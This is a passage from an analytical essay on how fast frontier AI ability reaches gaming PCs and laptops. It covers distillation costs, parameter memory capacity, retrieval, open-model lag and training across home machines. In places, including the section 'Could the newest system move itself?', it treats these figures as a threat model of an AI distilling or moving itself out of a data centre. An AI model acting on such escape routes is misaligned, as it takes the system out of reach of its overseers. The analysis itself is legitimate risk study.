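Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters the student and teacher use per token, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The terms are the compute needed to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text, and to train the teacher.

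Suppose a developer distils Large 4 into a student model with 30 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as without a teacher. Running the teacher on the same text adds about 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 5090 at full speed would need about 420 years for these two steps. If the teacher had also trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken another 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

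Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile only if a teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who needs one small model and has no teacher should train it directly. Companies that sell a large model have already trained a teacher, and can store its predictions and use them for several students. An AI could distil itself into a smaller successor while it had access to a data centre. A gaming PC could run such a successor, but would take too long to produce one by this method.

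### How many facts a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much memory a neural network needs to store a fact. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and other details drawn at random. Because the details were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record them and compare this with the number of parameters in the networks that learned them.

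The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the facts in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They counted the words in Wikipedia and estimated the number in the textbooks, but they guessed how many bits of fact those words contain.

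Poor training text can waste much of this capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, networks that met each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Putting a special marker before the useful passages, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, raised this to half. Better-organised training text could therefore let a small model store considerably more useful knowledge.

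Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of their trained networks. At 8 bits per parameter the networks kept all their facts, but at 4 bits they held only 0.7 bits of facts per parameter. A 32-gigabyte card can hold 32 billion parameters at 8 bits, which can store 8 gigabytes of facts. At 4 bits it can hold twice as many parameters but only 5.6 gigabytes of facts, so a smaller network at 8 bits is a better use of memory for storing facts. They tried only one method of rounding after training, and other methods might preserve more.

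Mixture-of-experts models store facts almost as well as ordinary networks of the same total size. A network with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet its capacity was lower by only a factor of 1.3. Keeping only the 49 billion parameters that Large 4 uses for one token would probably lose much of its knowledge, which is stored in the inactive experts.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with a different test. They trained small networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how much each network had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to record the strings with the network than without it. As they added more strings, the amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average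 only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

The networks in their table of capacities had only 80 thousand to 6.9 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model is a big extrapolation. In 2026, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used the same method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
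|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact met 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same as the 1,000-fold case, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |

The estimates vary fivefold depending on what the network has to store and how experimenters train it. The value of 2 bits per parameter is probably the most useful for estimating how much real knowledge a network can hold, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learned facts from sentences and could then use them to answer questions. All of these figures are measurements rather than theoretical limits, and a network with 8-bit parameters could in theory store up to 8 bits in each, four times what Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

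Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain has learned 10 gigabytes of information. A neural network that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would need 40 billion parameters to hold that much. At 8 bits of memory per parameter, they would fill 40 gigabytes, slightly more than one top gaming card has. His later ceiling of 100 gigabytes would take 400 billion parameters and 13 cards. Present-day networks therefore use about four bytes of card memory for each byte of knowledge.

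### Do methods of reasoning compress better than facts?

The space a model needs to store facts grows in proportion to their number, but a method of reasoning might take up little space however many problems it can solve. The rules of long division fit on half a page and work for numbers of any size. If skill at science consists mostly of such methods, a small model could in principle have nearly all of that skill.

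The main evidence that ability can fit into fewer parameters is the "densing law" of Xiao and colleagues. They calculated the density of 29 open models from their scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024 matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University (*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). If that rate applied to Large 4 and continued, a model that fits on one gaming card would match Large 4's benchmark scores in about 14 months.

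But density measures more than compression. To calculate it, Xiao and colleagues first trained six small models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for the error on test questions:

error = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

They then fixed D, the training text of the imaginary reference model, at one trillion tokens, and calculated how large N would have to be to match a given real model. Training a real model on 15 trillion tokens therefore raises its calculated effective size, even if its design is no better. As the real model's error approaches the second term, which no increase in N can reduce, its effective size grows without limit. So some of the rise in density probably comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

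In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) separated facts from reasoning more directly. His test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a particular museum. He compared score with size across 93 open models, which had from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by a roughly constant amount, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

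He then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, knowledge scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which he could not distinguish from zero. If knowledge had followed the densing law, they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. But scores on a test of graduate-level science did rise, by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

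This is good evidence that developers have not been storing more obscure facts in each parameter, but weaker evidence that they cannot. Developers who care about reasoning may choose training text with less trivia in it, and nobody knows how close their models are to the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The test is also biased towards large models, because Li removed any question that a weaker comparison model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. This helps to eliminate ambiguous questions but also strengthens the link between score and size. His paper is a preprint by a single author, so the result needs repeating.

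The evidence that reasoning compresses well has the same weakness as the catch-up estimates, because scores can also rise when a model trains on similar questions or reasons for longer. Li divides a network's parameters into shares for facts, methods and language, but he did not measure these shares, and real networks may not separate them neatly. Reasoning scores at a fixed network size have improved a lot, but how much further they can rise is unknown, and nobody has found the smallest network that can reason well enough to do new science.

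Facts and methods may also depend on each other. A chemist recognises a promising reaction partly because she remembers hundreds of similar ones, and a program with the same methods but few examples might fail to identify it. Whatever part of expert judgement consists of such memories will be about as hard to compress as other facts.

### Looking facts up

A small model does not need to store every fact in its parameters, because a search program can find passages related to the question and add them to the text the model reads before it answers. This is called retrieval. The collection of passages can be stored on an ordinary disk, because the program reads only a few pages at a time.

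The text of the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks would take up about 120 gigabytes before compression, at six bytes a word. Allen-Zhu and Li count 4.5 billion words in the English Wikipedia in early 2024 and estimate fewer than 16 billion in the textbooks. Storing that much text costs far less on a disk than in the memory of gaming cards. A language model also reads much faster than it writes, because the card can process all the tokens of a passage together. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a passage of 2,000 tokens, which takes a gaming card roughly a second.

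Retrieval works best for the rare facts that small models lack. Bojie Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that models were unreliable on less popular facts when they used only their own parameters and did better with retrieval. Retrieval helps less when the model doesn't know what to look for. A model can easily look up the melting point of a named compound, but it may never search for a theorem from another field that would solve its problem. Combining facts from a hundred papers may also take more text than a small model can handle at once. Retrieval therefore weakens the argument that a capable AI must be large because it must know a lot, but it probably cannot replace the background knowledge that an expert uses without looking anything up.

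### Thinking for longer

A small model can also make up for its size by working longer on each problem. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them, and tries again if they fail. Each step uses the same parameters, so the extra steps take more time but no more memory for parameters.

Using a smaller model to get more output looks attractive on a household machine. An RTX 5090 can run a 15-gigabyte model at up to 119 tokens a second, while the same PC running Large 4 from a solid-state drive would produce at most 0.6. The small model can write several pages in the time the large one takes to write a line. The card can also run dozens of attempts in parallel, so that the best one can be kept.

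More attempts help only if the program can recognise a good one. This is easy for code that must pass a set of tests and often possible for a mathematical proof, but much harder for a research plan whose success depends on an experiment nobody has done yet. More attempts also don't help if the small model has no chance of producing a crucial idea. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as the year a small museum opened.

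Long reasoning also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its working text to avoid recalculating them. In a model with 30 billion parameters, these results typically take up around 0.2 megabytes per token. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long would therefore need 20 gigabytes, more than a 32-gigabyte card has left after loading a 15-gigabyte model. The card also has to read the stored results again for each new token, so the model slows down as the text grows. Engineers can round the results to fewer bits or discard the oldest ones, at some risk that later reasoning becomes inconsistent with earlier steps.

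## How soon does frontier ability reach ordinary machines?

The combined effect of sparse designs, rounding, distillation and retrieval is easier to see in how long the best models that run on one gaming card take to match the best models in any data centre, since nobody can calculate it from theory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) that this delay was typically between 6 and 12 months.

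### Models that fit on one gaming card

The researchers first calculated the largest model that the top gaming card of the time could hold. At 4 bits, a parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, including the scales. They set aside roughly 7 gigabytes for a working text of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for other software. That left room for about 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. They then searched public leaderboards for the strongest open-weight models within those limits at each date.

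They compared these models with the frontier on four measures. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several benchmarks, including those two. On LM Arena, people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and their votes produce chess-style ratings. For each measure, the researchers fitted one trend line to the record scores of small models and another to those of frontier models, then averaged the gap between the lines in months.

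LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. By the time EXAONE appeared, the best closed model had reached 87%.

The lag was between six and seven and a half months on the three benchmark measures and just over 12 months on LM Arena. The benchmark results are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. LM Arena alone relies on people's votes rather than fixed questions, so its longer lag fits Epoch AI's warning that developers more often tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The lag in real use may therefore be somewhat longer than on the benchmarks. However, the small models were gaining 125 rating points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for the frontier models, so that gap was closing.

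An allowance of 8,000 tokens is small for reasoning models, some of which averaged 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stored results for a text of that length would fill about 16 gigabytes. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The 16-gigabyte estimate assumes about 0.8 megabytes per token, roughly four times what is typical for current models of this size, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

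### Open models of any size

The lag of open-weight models in general is a different quantity, though people often quote the two interchangeably. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open model of any size with the frontier on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, the researchers found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's score to be strictly higher. They think the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers don't always release their best models.

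*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattack skills. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

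Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* more recently estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills as of October 2026.

| Models compared with the frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming card, to August 2025 | Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| Fit on one gaming card, to August 2025 | MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| Fit on one gaming card, to August 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
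| Fit on one gaming card, to August 2025 | LM Arena | 12.4 months |
| Open, any size, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Open, any size, July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Open, any size, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The open-weight lag is the time until anyone with enough hardware can run a model as good as an earlier frontier model. Enough hardware may mean a rack of chips, since a model like Mistral's Large 4 needs 17 gaming cards even at 4 bits. Models that fit on one card are a subset of open models, so their lag can't be shorter when measured on the same test and date. The table can't be used to calculate how much longer it is, because the two sets of figures come from different tests, periods and methods.

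An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

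### Single-card models in 2026

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no newer study of gaming cards, but the data behind its May comparison allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. It is small enough to run on an RTX 5090 if rounded to 4 bits, which might lower its score a little. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the frontier had passed the Qwen model's level at least ten months earlier. The leading model in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points.

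Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar result in April for open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Leading ones matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before, even with step-by-step reasoning switched off. So the lag seems to have stayed within 6 to 12 months into spring 2026, probably towards the upper end.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis considered OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card (quoted in Willison 2025). By November 2026, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was running Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. At 4-bit precision, its parameters take up about 15 gigabytes.

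Laptops with more memory can hold larger models, but they read them more slowly than a gaming card would. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model for Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the period. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose sharply, from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only because many of its parameters are rounded to about 2 bits each. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a benchmark index has no natural zero, so a score of 47 doesn't mean 4.7 times the intelligence of a score of 10.

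Small models do less well as agents, which have to carry out long tasks using other programs. *Viability of local models for coding* describes trials in which the smaller models often got stuck in endless reasoning loops. Turning reasoning off made them faster, with results as good or slightly better. Models not specially trained to use other programs also tend to send them malformed instructions, which can stop an agent altogether.

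Even frontier models do not yet meet the standard of a good employee on some ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index. So if a gaming PC could run a model with the same benchmark scores a year later, that model would still not be a human-level AI.

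### Forecasts for 2027 and 2029

Two forecasts from 2026 of when particular abilities will reach household machines are more cautious than a simple extension of Epoch's lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called his estimate conservative. He meant a new, more efficient model, not a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Closed models had reached that level on the Intelligence Index by March 2026, so his date implies a lag of about 20 months.

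The other forecast is Saagar Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, which he published on his own website. "Mythos" refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model. AISI counted its jump in cyber ability in April 2026 among the largest it had ever observed. Pateder estimates when a model as good as Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air.

He thinks that for most jobs, intelligence beyond some level makes little difference. A smarter model is no better at planning a dinner, for example. As models improve, they reach that level for more tasks, and cheaper models can then take those tasks over. He assumes that benchmark scores will keep rising and that open models will stay about four months behind the frontier, with models small enough for a laptop further behind. His estimates cover machines costing about $1,000 to $5,000, depending on their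 memory.

Pateder considers his dates conservative because he assumes that laptops don't improve. But he says they apply only to benchmark scores, and that equal performance in real work will probably take another 6 to 12 months. If Epoch's lag applied to Fable 5, a model that runs on one gaming card would match it by about the middle of 2027. A cheap laptop has much less memory than a gaming card, which may explain some of the difference from Pateder's dates. His forecast is a reasonable extension of past trends, but it assumes that whatever makes Fable 5 good will fit into a few gigabytes.

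### What could lengthen the lag

Small models may not have room for some of the knowledge that makes large models good. Bojie Li tested models on obscure facts and found no measurable rise over time in how much models of a given size know. If frontier models improve by growing and knowing more, small models will fall further behind on tasks that need that knowledge, except where they can look it up.

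Developers have made up for small models' size by training them on more text. The amount of training text per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, and recent models were trained on about 20 times the amount that makes best use of a training budget. This can't go on indefinitely, because heavily trained models lose more performance when engineers round their weights to 4 bits.

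Long reasoning is another disadvantage for a household machine. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' answers were becoming five times as long each year. At the card's limit of 119 tokens a second for a 15-gigabyte model, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes nearly three minutes. After two more years of growth at that rate, the answer would be 500,000 tokens long and take at least 70 minutes. At 0.2 megabytes per token, its stored results would fill about 100 gigabytes. A data centre can spread such a job over several chips, but a gaming PC has to shorten the reasoning or discard some of it.

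Memory shortages have made gaming cards much more expensive. An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI did its study in August 2025 and about $6,600 in mid-November 2026. The four cards needed to hold Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes would have cost about $8,000 at the launch price and now cost about $26,400.

The lag on a given card can therefore stay the same while the lag for a given budget grows, though people who already own a suitable card are unaffected. New memory factories take years to build, and Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

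The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, have kept up partly by using loopholes in export controls and by training on the output of American models without permission. Anthropic competes with these developers and favours stricter controls, so its account is not neutral. If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes and preventing the unauthorised training would slow open models down.

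Chinese developers might also stop publishing their models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which one of them has a model as capable as Mythos. In one, the company publishes the model like any other, and in another, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries. If developers everywhere kept their best models secret, household machines would fall behind even if models were no harder to shrink than they are now.

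### What could shorten it

Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in a card's memory, which excludes larger mixture-of-experts models with some experts stored elsewhere. *VKUE*, a software developer's account of its own product, describes a model with 34.7 billion parameters running at 20 tokens a second on a laptop whose graphics chip has 8 gigabytes of memory. The experts stay in the laptop's ordinary memory, and the computer reads about 1.45 gigabytes per token, compared with 16.7 for a dense model of similar size. The claim is plausible because this reduction follows from the mixture-of-experts design. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running one of Google's Gemma 4 models on a server processor from 2016, whose cores spent much of their time waiting for memory.

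New designs may use memory better. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. This adds steps of calculation without adding parameters to store. The card usually has to read the layers again on each pass, so the method saves memory capacity but not bandwidth. The model scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, though no other model with as few active parameters scored higher.

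Developers could also try harder to build models for ordinary machines. Companies earn most from models in their own data centres and have little reason to make the best possible model for a consumer gaming card. The fast catch-up rates in training efficiency suggest that a well-funded attempt could shorten the lag by months.

### Could the newest system move itself?

In all these cases, people with data centres trained the small models, usually after somebody else had shown that the ability was possible. The lag is partly the time rival companies need to catch up, so it doesn't measure how quickly a developer could shrink its own new system, or how quickly the system could shrink itself.

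Distilling Large 4 into a model with 30 billion parameters would take a little over three days of computation in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The small model would fit on a gaming card but would probably be much less capable than Large 4.

Developers' own small models give some idea of how much ability is lost in a smaller model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, 12 days later. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 on the Capabilities Index, mini 148.7 and nano 146.2. The frontier had passed mini's score by August 2025 and nano's by April 2025, so mini was at least seven months behind and nano at least eleven, even though OpenAI had full access to its newest model. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so they may not fit on a gaming card. The uncertainty in the scores is also nearly as large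 as some of the differences between them.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make a small model that matched its large one, because the small model would cost far less to run. In March 2026 it evidently didn't know how. An AI much better than OpenAI's engineers at designing networks might manage it, but we can't infer how much better it would have to be from a record made entirely by human-led teams.

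## Can many cheap machines work as one system?

Many ordinary machines can run a large model together, so it doesn't have to be shrunk to fit on a single machine. They can also train a new model together, or each run a complete copy of a small model. Slow home connections hardly affect the independent copies, but they largely determine the speed of the other two arrangements.

| Arrangement | What each machine holds | What travels between machines | Main limit |
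|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | A complete model | Finished results, usually text | Memory of one machine, and how well the task divides |
| One model split across machines | A few layers | Intermediate results for every token | Delay |
| Joint training | A complete model or a few layers | Changes to the parameters, and sometimes intermediate results | Upload speed, delay and memory |

### Running one model across many homes

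Mistral's Large 4 fills 17 gaming cards at 4 bits per parameter. Suppose those cards are in 17 different homes. The first home runs its layers for the current token and sends the result, a list of perhaps 8,000 numbers, to the second home, and so on. The last home chooses the next token and sends it to the first, which cannot start until it arrives. Each token therefore needs 17 trips. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds:

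17 × 0.05 seconds = 0.85 seconds per token

Bandwidth has almost no effect on the delay. At 16 bits each, 8,000 numbers take up 16 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second line sends in 1.3 milliseconds. Reading the parameters on all the cards takes only about 14 milliseconds in total. Some of the delay is physically unavoidable, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre.

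Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give delays of less than 10 microseconds for the links inside a data centre. With delays that short, the 17 trips take under a fifth of a millisecond, and the same cards could produce about 70 tokens a second instead of roughly one.

The 17 homes would take about 2.4 hours to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens. A single gaming PC that loads the experts from a very fast solid-state drive would take about 5 hours, so 16 more homes only about double the speed. The homes could be somewhat faster if a small model predicted several tokens ahead and the large one checked them all in one round.

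The cards could produce many more tokens in total by handling many conversations at once, because with only one, each card is idle while a token travels between the others. The lines could carry up to about 780 tokens a second across all conversations, if the cards had enough memory for them. That would suit a service with many users, but it would not speed up one long chain of reasoning.

Home machines also go offline. If each home is available 99% of the time, all 17 are available together only 84% of the time, so the system needs spare machines that hold the same layers.

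Volunteers have run large models in this way. *Petals* (2022) describes software that spreads a model over their machines, compresses it to 8 bits per parameter and balances the load. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) adds a way to keep running when machines drop out, and applies it to models with more than 50 billion parameters. One such model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and needed over 350 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, it would barely fit on six of today's top gaming cards, and six network trips of 50 milliseconds each would take 0.3 seconds per token.

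### Training over home connections

In the usual method of training on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the machines exchange the adjustments they want to make and apply the average. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is 2 terabytes. Over a line of 100 megabits a second, sending it takes:

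2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

Servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, and chips within one server exchange hundreds. At 50 gigabytes a second, sending the same 2 terabytes takes 40 seconds. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* that, even in data centres, moving data will hold back training runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

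A training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model by the usual method would take 5,000 years over typical household connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second.

DiLoCo, a training method developed at Google DeepMind, lets groups of machines communicate far less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model alone for a fixed number of steps. The groups then average their changes and all continue from the result. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reported that eight groups did as well as machines that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication.

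The method becomes less efficient as more groups join. Epoch AI calculates from the results of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 groups, but if the pattern continued, that many would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

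DiLoCo doesn't solve the memory problem, because every group must hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the machine stores each parameter along with its latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. A single 32-gigabyte gaming card can therefore train a model with only about 2 billion parameters, though it can run one with well over 30 billion.

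### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using DiLoCo on up to 14 groups of eight H100 data-centre chips. The groups synchronised every 100 steps and rounded their updates to 8 bits.

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run completed by late 2026, measured by computation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained this 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did, though no more than 20 contributed to any one update.

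Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes. It then sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder to add to its next update. This made each update 146 times smaller, at about 2 gigabytes.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average, over lines limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. That time is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates, because downloading 19 of them over one such line takes ten minutes. Perhaps each participant had several lines. Even with one line each, the chips would have been computing about 60% of the time, so the method would still have worked.

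The finished model scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. That is slightly higher than the score of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but would find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant-72B was trained without a large data centre, but not on cheap machines. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, has a rival method that splits the model between machines, so each needs only one chip. In 2026 the company used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach in one place. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion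 tokens to save money, so the run tested the method but did not produce a finished model.

Avraham and colleagues used a similar method on home computers. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The model had seven parts, and each machine held one. To reduce traffic between machines, the designers restricted the intermediate results to a form that takes up a hundredth of the space. Machines with the same part averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while they continued training.

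Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable data-centre run. The delay between machines and the speed of their cards limited the run, while bandwidth above the minimum required to join made no difference.

The company kept the first and last parts on its own machines and, alongside the volunteers, ran four more for each part in between, 44 in all. The total computation was modest, equal to what about 42 RTX 5090 cards could do in 40 days at full speed, although many of the contributed cards were slower and few stayed for the whole run.

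| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 groups of 8 H100 chips |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 groups of 8 B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributed, mostly consumer cards, and 44 of the company's |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100 chips |

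Claims about the "largest" run are often based only on parameter count. By that measure Orion-100B ranks above Covenant-72B, even though Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much computation. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained in July 2025, but parameter count alone does not establish that the run was the largest. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a trillion-parameter run that was then only a plan.

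### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as training the largest models did. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

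Epoch AI doubts that they will hold. It expects engineers to cope with slow connections but thinks the projects will struggle to attract enough hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly enough to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison. Its equipment is worth some $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and its machines cannot train neural networks. These comparisons suggest that internet projects could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

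Slow connections are somewhat less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the width of every layer means a machine sends twice as much data but does four times as much arithmetic, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting. Avraham and colleagues point out that part of this gain disappears when the model has to be cut into more pieces to fit the machines' memory, because each piece adds another data transfer.

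Training a model to reason suits scattered machines better than teaching it to predict text. Much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a program then scores. Each machine can generate attempts alone and needs only an occasional fresh copy of the model's parameters. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way with more than 800 machines, and generating the attempts took four times as much computation as updating the parameters. Home machines with a top gaming card could do much of this work once somebody else has trained the original model.

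Large companies are also learning to train models across several sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate development. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be an enormous data centre, so success would be little evidence that gaming PCs could do the same.

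### A million small copies or one large mind?

Independent copies avoid nearly all of these difficulties, since they exchange only text. But some jobs take just as long however many workers share them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and N machines divide the rest equally, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

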